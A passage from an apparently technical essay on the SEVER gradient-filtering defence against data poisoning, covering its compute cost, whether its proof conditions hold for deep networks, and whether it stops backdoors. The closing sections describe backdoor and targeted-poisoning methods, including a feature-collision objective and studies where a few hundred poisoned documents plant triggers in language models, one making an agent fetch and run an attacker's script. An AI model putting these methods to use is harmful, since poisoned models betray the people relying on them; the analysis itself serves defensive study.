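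$$\sqrt{11} + \sqrt{24} + 1 \approx 9.2.$$

With a million parameters, 20 iterations achieve this with a probability above 90%, whatever the other variances are. A few more iterations or a second random start would raise that probability.

We can estimate the computing time by counting matrix multiplications. An ordinary training step needs about three per layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the directional derivative also needs about three. Multiplying by $G$ or by $G^\top$ therefore takes about as long as one epoch, which is one pass of ordinary training through the data. Twenty iterations plus the final scoring take about as long as 41 epochs, and three iterations plus scoring take about as long as 7.

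For a small image classifier that trains for 100 epochs, this is affordable.

### How many rounds can an adversary force?

These figures are for one round of filtering. Each round checks only one direction, so an adversary can force many rounds by spreading the bad examples over many directions. With 1% corruption, it could split the bad gradients into 100 equal groups and put each group at least $360\sigma$ out along a different axis, half on each side. Each group then adds at least $13\sigma^2$ to the variance along its own axis, and the filter may need a separate round for each group. A filter based on distance from the mean would miss these groups, because clean gradients that vary by $\sigma$ in each of a million directions typically lie about $1{,}000\sigma$ from their mean.

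Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, note that the original filter may need on the order of $d$ calls to power iteration, which would take total time of order $nd^2$. SEVER also retrains the network in each round, so a hundred rounds would mean training it a hundred times.

SEVER can avoid some of this retraining by filtering repeatedly at the same parameters until the variance is small, and only then training again. The proof allows this because its argument about which examples the filter removes holds at every parameter setting. Retraining is still necessary to expose outliers whose gradients were zero, like those in the Enron experiments, so the only proven limit is still $n$ rounds.

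### Faster estimators

The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues avoids the long sequence of filters. It starts with a guess for the mean and looks for weights on the points that make their spread around the guess small in every direction, with a cap on each weight so that no small group can dominate. If such weights exist, the weighted average is an accurate estimate. If they don't, the solution to a related optimisation problem shows which way the guess is wrong, and the algorithm uses that direction to move the guess closer to the true mean by a constant factor.

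This takes time of order $nd$, multiplied by logarithmic factors and a power of $1/\varepsilon$. It works under ε-corruption with $\varepsilon < 1/3$, and needs on the order of $d\log d/\varepsilon$ examples when the clean data has bounded covariance. Dong, Hopkins and Li's 2019 quantum entropy scoring method also runs in nearly linear time, but Diakonikolas and Kane explain that it does so by building on the filter.

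Cheng and colleagues suggest their algorithm as a faster subroutine for robust learning methods, including SEVER. It fits most naturally into the method that estimates a robust gradient at every step. SEVER's proof relies on a count of removed examples, and an estimator that returns only an accurate mean doesn't provide that count.

The streaming paper uses a filter that handles many directions at once. It repeatedly multiplies random vectors by a matrix close to the covariance, which gives a small set of vectors that together cover all the directions of large variance. It scores each point by its projections onto these vectors and reduces the weight of points with high scores. The number of rounds then grows with powers of $\log d$ instead of with $d$.

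Using only a few rounds also saves memory. A streaming algorithm cannot list the points it has removed when there are far more points than fit in memory, but it can store the filters that removed them. Each filter consists of a threshold and a direction with $d$ coordinates, so storing $d$ rounds of filters would take about $d^2$ memory, while storing a few rounds takes memory nearly proportional to $d$.

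Diakonikolas and colleagues prove two versions of this result:

| | Several passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | nearly proportional to $d$ | nearly proportional to $d$ |
| Examples needed (bounded covariance) | about $d/\varepsilon$ | about $d^2/\varepsilon$ |
| For $d = 10^6$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ | $10^8$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Adversary | ε-corruption | chooses a corrupted distribution in advance |

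The one-pass adversary can add and remove probability mass, so it is stronger than Huber's, but it never sees the sample. The algorithm depends on this restriction because it uses a fresh batch of data for every multiplication, and the batches must all come from the same distribution. An adversary that saw the data and controlled their order could make the batches differ. It is an open question whether any one-pass algorithm can handle such an adversary with much less than $d^2$ memory.

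These are important theoretical results, but a "nearly linear" bound can leave out large factors. With 60,000 examples, a million parameters, 1% corruption and all unspecified constants set to 1, the multi-pass algorithm stores about 8,500 vectors of length $d$, or 34 GB, and needs about 118,000 matrix-vector products. The plain filter needs much less computation if it runs for only a few rounds, as it did in SEVER's experiments. It also doesn't need to store old filters, because a list of which examples remain takes less than 8 kilobytes.

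The streaming paper also applies its estimators to learning, with one-pass results for linear and logistic regression, where the loss is convex. For non-convex losses, it considers a distributed setting in which a central machine requests gradients from many workers and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the workers may send anything. The central machine saves memory by requesting the gradients again instead of storing them, much as SEVER could recompute a network's gradients. However, the slope guarantee in this case assumes that the honest workers' gradients are well behaved at every parameter setting.

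### The cost of per-example gradients

Ordinary training computes only the average of the examples' gradients, which is much faster than computing each one separately. Liu and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One epoch took 37 seconds with ordinary training, 146 seconds with a method that discards the examples with the longest gradients, and 55 seconds with their own method, which uses only the gradient at the loss layer.

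The 146-second method differs from SEVER in that it doesn't look for a top singular vector and it computes per-example gradients throughout training. SEVER needs those gradients only at the end of each training run. In Liu and colleagues' test, computing per-example gradients with the Opacus library made an epoch about four times as slow on one network.

Power iteration can avoid these gradients altogether, as described above. Another option is to store them more compactly. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of example $i$ is an outer product $b_i a_i^\top$, where $a_i$ is the layer's input and $b_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but $a_i$ and $b_i$ have only 2,000 entries between them. For 60,000 examples, these vectors take 480 MB, compared with 240 GB for the full gradients.

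These vectors are enough to compute every inner product that the filter needs. If $V$ is the part of $v$ belonging to this layer, written as a matrix, the projection of the gradient onto it is

$$b_i^\top V a_i,$$

and the inner product of the gradients of examples $i$ and $j$ is $(a_i\cdot a_j)(b_i\cdot b_j)$. Adding these up over the layers gives the inner products of the full gradients. With 60,000 examples, a table of the inner products between all pairs takes 14.4 GB, however many parameters the network has, and its top eigenvector gives the same outlier scores after centring.

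Ian Goodfellow described a version of this trick for gradient lengths in 2015. Researchers now use it, under the name "ghost clipping", in differentially private training, which limits each example's influence. PyTorch and JAX, two widely used deep-learning libraries, also have built-in functions for directional derivatives.

The saving in storage is smaller for convolutional networks and language models, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image or a text. The gradient of one example is a sum of outer products, one for each position. With 1,000 positions, the factors for the layer described above take two million numbers per example, which is more than the gradient takes. The software can still compute the projection at each position, add it to a running total and discard the factors.

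### Batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples in the batch, so that example's own gradient is no longer clearly defined. Liu and colleagues say this prevents the software from computing the gradients in parallel. For their timings, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which normalises each example separately. They also left methods that need per-example gradients out of their main image classification tests.

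This is a serious problem for methods that filter during training, but less so for SEVER. After training, a network with batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages instead of those of the current batch, so each example has its own loss and gradient again. However, SEVER's theorem requires the average gradient to be close to zero, and this may not hold for the new loss because the network was trained on a slightly different one. Freezing the averages and training a little longer before filtering is a simple remedy. The corrupted examples have also influenced the averages, so it would be better to recompute them after each removal.

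### The cost of retraining

We can use Liu and colleagues' timings to estimate how long SEVER would take on their image network. For the table, we assume 100 epochs of training and use the matrix multiplication counts above. Actual times would depend on the software.

| Step | Passes through the data | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Training the network once | 100 | 62 minutes |
| Filtering, 3 iterations, no per-example gradients | 7 | 4 minutes |
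| Filtering, 20 iterations, no per-example gradients | 41 | 25 minutes |
| Filtering, 20 iterations, recomputing per-example gradients each time | 21 | 51 minutes |

Four rounds of training and filtering, with 20 iterations in each, would take just under six hours, compared with one hour for ordinary training. About 70% of the six hours would go on training and the rest on filtering. SEVER is therefore slow but clearly possible for a network of this size.

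Some of the retraining may be avoidable too. The theorem holds for any base learner that reaches an approximate critical point, so each round can start from the previous parameters instead of from scratch. If the filter has removed only a few examples, retraining could take far fewer than 100 epochs. But after any removal, SEVER still needs some further training and at least one more pass to check the gradients at the new parameters.

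Memory is still not the obstacle for a large language model. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the filter has to hold the parameters, $v$ and the running sum, which together take 1.2 TB in 32-bit numbers. Training with Adam, a standard optimiser, already needs 1.6 TB for the parameters, a gradient and two running averages of the same size. A cluster that can train the model should therefore have enough memory to filter its data.

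Computing time is a bigger problem. Language models typically go through most of their training data only about once, so an epoch is roughly the whole training run. A filter with 20 iterations would take about 41 times as much computation as training the model, and one with three iterations about seven times as much. Finding $v$ on a random sample and then scoring all the data once would take much less, but a low score would certify the result only if the sample captured the variance in every direction. Removing any examples would still require more training, and retraining from scratch would double the training computation.

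Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset, is much more manageable. With three epochs of fine-tuning, a 20-iteration filter would take about 14 times as much computation as the fine-tuning itself, but for a few thousand examples that is still very little compared with the original training.

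## Do the conditions of the proof hold for deep networks?

Even with unlimited computing power, SEVER's guarantee for a deep network would depend on the theorem's two conditions, which must hold at every permitted parameter setting. The variance condition requires the good gradients to have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and the average condition requires their average to be within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the clean population gradient.

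### A million parameters and 60,000 examples

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples in Proposition B.5 is $dL^2/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)$, where $L$ is the largest distance between any clean gradient and the population gradient. For a million parameters and 1% corruption, this is $10^{14}$ if the gradients are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Even if $L$ were no larger than $\sigma$, the number would be $10^8$, about 1,700 times the 60,000 examples in the previous section's memory estimate.

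The proposition shows only that this many examples are sufficient, so 60,000 might still be enough. To find out, we can pick one parameter setting before seeing the data and work out what the conditions require there.

The average of $n$ isotropic gradients typically differs from the population gradient by $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, which is $4.1\sigma$ for 60,000 examples. The average condition allows a difference of only $0.1\sigma$. Reducing the error to that level takes $d/\varepsilon$ examples, so for isotropic gradients a hundred million are necessary even at a single parameter setting.

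The variance condition fails too. With 60,000 gradients in a million dimensions, chance alone makes some directions look much more variable than they are. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, the largest variance of the clean sample in any direction is about

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \approx 25.8\,\sigma^2 .$$

SEVER's threshold is $12\sigma^2$, so it would start removing clean examples even from an uncorrupted dataset. Each removal increases $d/n$ and therefore the variance, so the filter would continue until almost no examples were left. A clean dataset would need about 165,000 examples for its variance to fall below the threshold.

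The user could make the variance condition hold for the sample by multiplying $\sigma$ by 5.1, but this would raise the filter's threshold to about $310\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the original value. Bad examples making up 1% of the data could then shift the average gradient by $1.7\sigma$ without triggering the filter, compared with $0.33\sigma$ if clean data were unlimited.

A better threshold doesn't solve the problem. An attack that adds less than $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n} = 4.1\sigma^2$ to the variance along its direction leaves the largest variance of the sample essentially unchanged, and the top singular vector is then almost orthogonal to the attack. With 1% corruption, such an attack can shift the average gradient by $0.2\sigma$ without showing up in the outlier scores.

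### Real gradients vary mostly in a few directions

The gradients of trained networks are far from isotropic. *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) measured the covariance of centred per-example gradients in a small image network with 78,000 parameters. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about ten directions had very large variance. On the order of a hundred more had smaller variances that still stood out from the rest, and the remaining directions had small and fairly even variances.

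The class structure probably explains these numbers. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient of an example with input $x$ and label $y$ is

$$J(x)^\top\big(p(x) - e_y\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ has a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere, and $J(x)$ describes how the class scores change with the parameters. Examples of the same class on which the network makes similar mistakes have similar gradients. Ten classes produce about ten main gradient directions, and pairing each class with those the network confuses it with produces about a hundred.

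Language models don't have a short list of classes, and the results for them are less clear-cut. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) computed one gradient for each of 512 held-out text sequences and looked at one weight matrix at a time. In a 12-layer model with 394 million parameters, the gradients were more concentrated for some matrices than for others. A single $\sigma$ for the whole network would therefore fit some of its parts badly. The spectra they computed also differ slightly from the ones SEVER would use, because they did not subtract the average gradient.

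The effective rank of the gradients is their total variance divided by their largest variance in any one direction. If it is $r$, the average of $n$ clean gradients differs from the population gradient by about $\sigma\sqrt{r/n}$, so the condition on the average needs only $r/\varepsilon$ examples at one fixed setting of the parameters. For example, suppose 10 of a million directions have variance 100, another 100 have variance 10, and the rest have variance 0.001. Each group contributes about 1,000 to the total variance, so the effective rank is about 30.

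The table compares this with what Proposition B.5 requires at 1% corruption. It takes $L^2$ to be $r\sigma^2$, its smallest possible value, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Effective rank | Average condition at one fixed setting | Both conditions at every setting (Proposition B.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (isotropic) | $10^8$ | $10^{14}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^5$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 30 | 3,000 | $3\times10^9$ |

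An effective rank of 30 means that 60,000 examples are plenty for a fixed parameter setting. This is a good reply to the objection that networks have too many parameters for their data. However, it doesn't remove the factor $d$ from Proposition B.5, because the proof must also cover a $d$-dimensional set of possible parameter settings.

The effective rank also does not stay low at all of those settings. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) describes a small experiment with a network of 7,154 parameters and 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. When the network fitted the real labels, the variances dropped quickly from the largest to the smallest. When it fitted random labels, they hardly dropped at all. So the effective rank can be low where a network has learned real patterns and high where it has memorised noise, and the theorem's conditions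 cover both kinds of setting.

### A few large variances leave room for an attack

Diakonikolas and colleagues recognised that low effective rank has a drawback for SEVER. They wrote that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones, and that a better version of SEVER would exploit this.

In the illustration above, the ten main directions require $\sigma$ to be 10, so the threshold is 1,200 in every direction, including those where clean gradients have a standard deviation of only 0.03. If 1% of the examples have gradients displaced by 340 along one of these low-variance directions, they add about 1,140 to its variance. This is below the threshold, so the filter does nothing, and the average gradient moves by 3.4, more than a hundred times the clean standard deviation in that direction.

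Lowering the threshold below 100 would make the filter act on clean data, starting with the ten class directions. An attack that adds slightly less than 100 to the variance in another direction could shift the average gradient by almost 1, yet the filter would still check a class direction first.

One remedy is to rescale the gradients so that the clean ones have equal variance in all directions. An attack in a direction that had low variance before rescaling would then stand out. But equal variance in all directions means an effective rank of a million, so the sample-size problem returns in full. Rescaling also requires estimating the clean covariance robustly, which is harder than estimating the mean.

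Centring the gradients separately within each class, as Diakonikolas and colleagues did in their classification tests, is a less demanding but partial remedy. It removes the differences between the class averages, which probably account for much of the variance in the main directions, but leaves the differences between ordinary and unusual examples of the same class.

### Would the filter remove rare examples?

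A successful attack consists of a small group of examples with large gradients that point the same way. A rare but genuine group that the network has not yet learned can produce the same pattern. If 0.5% of the photographs in a dataset show an unusual breed of dog, and their gradients lie 100 units from the mean along a shared direction, they add about 50 to the variance in that direction. The same number of forged examples with the same gradients would add the same amount. The 2017 filter had this problem with the genetic data, where it removed some real people from small populations.

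For deep networks this is an inference from the geometry. The measurements by Nicolas and colleagues do not settle it, though they seem reassuring at first. At each training step, the researchers removed the part of the average gradient in the high-variance directions. This did not slow training on CIFAR-10 or on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and even led to slightly lower loss and higher accuracy. They concluded that these directions contain mostly noise.

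However, Nicolas and colleagues removed directions from the gradients and kept all the examples. The photographs of the unusual dogs would contribute to the average gradient in every other direction, so the network could still learn from them, whereas SEVER would delete them. Projecting out suspicious directions might be a gentler defence than deleting examples, but Nicolas and colleagues designed the method to make gradients easier to compress and did not test it on corrupted data.

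The danger of removing clean examples is greatest for the version of SEVER in the original experiments, which removes a fixed fraction of the data even if the variance is normal. Late in training, a network fits most clean examples well, so their gradients are small and a few hard examples can have nearly all the high scores. Suppose 600 of 60,000 examples are genuine but hard. With the settings from the regression tests and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, four rounds would remove about 1,200 examples, which could easily include all 600. The full algorithm would keep them if the user had set $\sigma$ high enough, but a higher $\sigma$ also lets an attacker do more damage.

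### When a network fits everything, its gradients vanish

The analysis so far applies to parameters chosen before we see the data. Training chooses parameters to fit the data, and a large network may fit the corrupted examples as well as the clean ones.

Suppose the table of ten flats also lists their addresses, and the model gets one extra weight $b$ for each address, so that it predicts $wx + b$. The model now has eleven parameters for ten examples. As before, an adversary changes the price of the most expensive flat from 11 to 0. Gradient descent from zero fits all ten prices exactly and ends at $w = 165/111 \approx 1.49$. For a new flat at an address not in the table, the model predicts $1.49x$, whereas it would have predicted $1.98x$ without the adversary's change.

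In the original one-parameter model, the same forgery lowered the slope from 2 to 1.5, and the forged row had a gradient of 37.5, while no other gradient was larger than 12. In the new model, the damage is about the same, but all ten gradients are zero. The mean outlier score is therefore zero, so SEVER stops after the first round and returns the damaged model.

Deep networks behave similarly. With squared loss, each example's gradient contains the difference between the prediction and the target as a factor. With cross-entropy, it contains the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Both differences shrink to zero as the network fits the example, even if the label is wrong.

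This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average condition fails for the memorised model. The good training gradients average to zero, but the clean population loss has a slope of $11 \times (1.49 - 2) \approx -5.6$ in the direction of $w$. With one corrupted row in ten, the condition allows a gap of $\sigma\sqrt{0.1}$, so it could hold only if $\sigma$ were at least about 18. With $\sigma$ that large, the theorem's conclusion would be true but useless, because it would permit a slope of 5.6.

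The same argument applies whenever the permitted parameter settings include one that fits all the clean training examples but does badly on new data. The average condition is false at that setting for any small $\sigma$, so no proof can establish it. The proof of the guarantee would have to exclude such settings or show that training never reaches them.

Retraining, which exposed the hidden outliers in the Enron test, doesn't help much either, because a network with enough spare capacity can fit the remaining outliers again.

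### How completely do networks memorise wrong labels?

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can reach perfect training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels (cited in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, 2026). Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST images, some with random labels. After 200 epochs, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on new images had fallen.

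Memorisation takes time, however. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracked multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) as they trained on data with 20% to 80% label noise. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, the network still predicted the *true* label for 96% of the corrupted training examples with 20% noise, and for 83% with 80% noise. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23.

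After 200 epochs the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the corrupted labels, but no run with corrupted labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, so some gradients remained for a filter to use. With 20% noise, the corrupted examples that the network had not memorised made up between 0.4% and 0.8% of the training set. SEVER might well find these, but the memorised ones would stay in the data because their gradients are close to zero.

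### A small slope does not identify a good network

The theorem bounds only the gradient, and a small gradient is a reliable sign of a good model only when the loss is convex. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for corrupted labels also bounds the clean gradient, and they state only as a hypothesis that a smaller gradient leads to better generalisation.

The two-weight model of flat prices, which predicts $w_1w_2x$, shows how misleading the slope can be. The right value of $w_1w_2$ is 2. The gradient of the clean loss has length

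$$11\,|w_1w_2 - 2|\,\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}.$$

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Predicted price | Length of the clean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | $0.0025x$ | 1.6 |
| 1.38 | 1.38 | $1.9x$ | 2.1 |
| 19 | 0.1 | $1.9x$ | 20.9 |

In the table, a nearly worthless model has a smaller gradient than a nearly correct one. The last two rows make the same predictions, but their gradients differ by a factor of ten because the weights are balanced differently between the layers. In deep networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, one layer can likewise be scaled up and the next scaled down without changing the predictions. So even from a correct bound on the gradient, we can infer little about how good a model is unless we also know something about the size and balance of its weights.

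In practice, gradient descent rarely gets stuck at a setting as bad as the one in the first row. The more serious problem is that a large network can fit the same training set in many ways. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels differed substantially on unseen images. Their training gradients were all close to zero, so unless the tiny differences from zero carry useful information, no score based on those gradients can be used to predict which network would do best on new data.

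### Stopping before the network learns the wrong labels

Networks tend to learn the true pattern before they memorise the exceptions, so one answer is to stop training early. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that this works in a simplified setting.

The proof requires that the inputs form $K$ tight clusters of roughly equal size, and that all inputs in a cluster share the same true label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least $\delta$. An adversary may change at most a fraction $\rho$ of the labels *in each cluster*. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the weights into that layer.

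If $\rho \le \delta/8$, the clusters are tight enough, and the hidden layer is wide enough, then after a certain number of steps the network very probably predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and for every new input that lies in one of the clusters. The necessary width and number of steps depend on the clusters, not on the number of examples.

The proof works because the network gives similar outputs for nearly identical inputs. Early in training, its prediction for a cluster of such inputs moves towards their average label. If the true label is 1 and an adversary has changed 20% of the labels to −1, the average is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1. To fit the wrong labels, the network would have to give very different outputs for inputs that are almost the same. That takes many more steps, and the paper proves that the weights must also move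 far from where they started.

With two classes at −1 and 1, $\delta$ is 2 and the theorem allows 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the limit drops to 2.8%. In the experiments, half the MNIST labels were random, well above this limit, and the early-stopped network still predicted the true labels of its training images with around 100% accuracy. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak say the effect is less pronounced for richer data and architectures.

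The limit on each cluster is essential, but ε-corruption does not impose one. If there are 100 clusters of equal size, an adversary who controls 1% of the labels can change every label in one cluster. The network then learns the wrong label there as quickly as it learns the right labels elsewhere. An adversary who can also forge inputs can create a new cluster. Early stopping therefore works against scattered errors, which are hard for a network to learn, but not against the coordinated errors that SEVER targets.

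Choosing when to stop training is also difficult, because whether a model first learns the rule or memorises the wrong labels depends on the task. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a model trained on sums with some wrong answers gave the right answer to almost all of the mislabelled sums within 4,000 steps, and only later memorised the wrong answers. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which also used arithmetic, found that models memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on new problems improved substantially only much later. Stopping early would then keep the memorised errors and prevent the model from learning the rule. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also cites a theoretical model in which small networks with moderate label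 noise can generalise better again late in training.

### Filtering during training

A filter that runs during training can act while the corrupted examples still have large gradients. The robust gradient descent of Diakonikolas and colleagues filters at every step, and Liu and colleagues filter within each mini-batch, the small random set of examples used for one step. Much of the work on noisy labels relies on the same timing. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the basic principle of this work, the small-loss hypothesis that examples whose loss stays small during training very likely have correct labels.

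At epoch 5, the multilayer perceptron trained with 20% noise disagreed with nearly all of the wrong labels. The vector $p(x) - e_y$ has length close to $\sqrt2$ when a network confidently predicts a different class from the label, and close to zero when it confidently agrees, so wrong labels could produce a clear signal. But randomly wrong labels in a ten-class problem involve 90 combinations of true and false class, so their gradients don't all point the same way. A filter that checks one direction at a time may need many rounds to find them.

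Filtering at every step allows a different good set at each parameter setting, so in principle the proof's conditions need to hold only at the settings that training visits. Parameter settings where the network memorises its training data are then harmless if training avoids them.

To avoid them, the filter has to keep working throughout training, because removed examples can return at the next step. If it misses a bad example one time in five over 100 epochs, the network still trains on that example about 20 times. In the experiments, multilayer perceptrons memorised half of the corrupted labels in about 20 epochs. Once the network has memorised an example, the example's gradient vanishes and the filter can no longer find it. SEVER's rule that removed examples stay out would prevent these repeated exposures, but a genuine example removed by mistake early on could never return.

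The average condition may fail even with perfect filtering. A large network trained only on clean examples can fit all of them, and its training gradients then vanish although the population gradient does not. Such networks often predict well anyway, so a more useful guarantee for deep learning would be that training with a filter produces a network about as good as one trained on the clean examples alone. SEVER's theorem doesn't establish this, and a proof would be hard because small changes early in training can lead a network to a different solution.

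## Would the guarantee, if it held, stop backdoors and targeted poisoning?

Even if SEVER's theorem held for deep networks and bounded the clean loss itself, an adversary could still plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen trigger. The theorem concerns the average over clean data, and triggered inputs have almost no weight in that average.

### A backdoored model can have a perfect clean loss

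Suppose the table of ten flats has an extra column $z$, which is 1 if the listing contains a certain code word and 0 otherwise. No genuine listing contains it. The model now predicts the price as $wx + vz$. An adversary replaces the two flats of size 1 with two identical listings for a flat of size 5, each with the code word and a price of zero. Least squares then gives $w = 2$ and $v = -10$, which fits both forged rows exactly and keeps the right slope for all other flats.

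On clean data $z$ is always 0, so the clean loss doesn't depend on $v$. The trained model therefore has the lowest possible clean loss and a clean gradient of exactly zero, which is the best result SEVER's theorem could guarantee. But anyone who adds the code word to a listing lowers the predicted price by 10. SEVER would not remove the forged rows, because their gradients are zero.

The trigger may occasionally occur in clean data, but this makes little difference. If one clean input in a million contains it, and the gradients on those inputs average $100\sigma$, they add $0.0001\sigma$ to the clean gradient, far less than the $0.82\sigma$ that SEVER's bound allows at 1% corruption.

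The assumptions of SEVER's theorem for linear regression exclude this attack, because they require the clean inputs to vary in every direction and here $z$ never varies. Large networks presumably have many directions that the clean data do not constrain.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The adversary picks one input in advance, such as a photograph of a particular person, and corrupts the training data so that the model misclassifies it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe several ways to do this. In a feature collision attack, the adversary starts from an ordinary training image $x_b$ of the class it wants the model to predict. It then looks for an image $x$ that minimises

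$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the target photograph and $f$ gives the features that a pretrained network computes. The first term brings the poisoned image close to the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like $x_b$, so its label still seems correct. A classifier that learns from such images tends to give the target the same label. One photograph has practically no weight in the clean average, so the clean loss hardly changes.

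### Backdoors need spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a backdoor is possible in binary classification. Their adversary takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true class, gives them the opposite label and puts them in the training set. The learner picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. The attack succeeds if some classifier fits all the training data, including the poisoned examples, and the one the learner picks misclassifies nearly all triggered inputs.

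Manoj and Blum define a model class's memorisation capacity as the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in all $2^k$ possible ways while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. A backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce.

For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions whose clean data occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d - s$. (The code word gives the table of flats one such unused dimension.) With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the adversary doesn't need to know where the data lie. If the data fill a convex region, linear classifiers through the origin have no spare capacity and are safe from backdoors.

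The number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the complexity of the model class and the success rate the adversary wants, but it doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. So with enough clean data, $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like and the backdoor still works.

Manoj and Blum also ask whether a defender has to find the poisoned examples. They judge a classifier by its robust loss, which is the share of clean inputs that it gets wrong when each input carries the worst permitted trigger. A backdoored model can have a low clean loss, but its robust loss is high. They prove that filtering out backdoor examples and learning with low robust loss are nearly equivalent:

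- Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset that some classifier fits with low robust loss. Then the learner can find a classifier with low robust loss on new data.
- Suppose a method can learn such a classifier when up to a fraction $2\alpha$ of the data is poisoned, with $\alpha$ at most 1/6. Then there is also a filter that works when the fraction is $\alpha$.

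This supports filtering as a strategy, but SEVER doesn't meet the conditions. The learner in these results is given the set of permitted triggers and, after filtering, trains against the worst of them, whereas SEVER uses no information about triggers and retrains on the ordinary loss. The proofs also require that the robust loss has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, and that there are enough clean examples relative to that dimension. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments of this type cannot explain why neural networks generalise, so their theory doesn't automatically cover deep learning.

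### A few hundred documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, similarly found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model depends little on the amount of clean data. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter at every size, and also tried half and double that amount at the two smaller sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

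The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

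The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If poisoned and clean documents are about equally long, we can use these shares as $\varepsilon$. For the largest model,

$$\sqrt\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.0000016} \approx 0.0013,$$

so SEVER's theorem would bound the clean gradient by about $0.01\sigma$, including the constant of 7.8. For the smallest model the bound would be $0.046\sigma$. The guarantee thus becomes almost five times as strong as the model and its dataset grow, but the backdoor works just as well.

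### Does only the number of poisoned examples matter?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for a more harmful backdoor. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models to operate a command line. The backdoor was meant to make the model download and run a script from the attacker's server when a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic".

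With 0.1% poisoned data, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of such requests, and in about half of all individual attempts. Its average score on standard benchmarks after pretraining was within one point of the unpoisoned model's, so testing on clean inputs would not have revealed the problem. But 250 documents had no effect at any model size Hu and colleagues tried, though they ran each setting only once. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents seem to be enough only for a very simple backdoor, and more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

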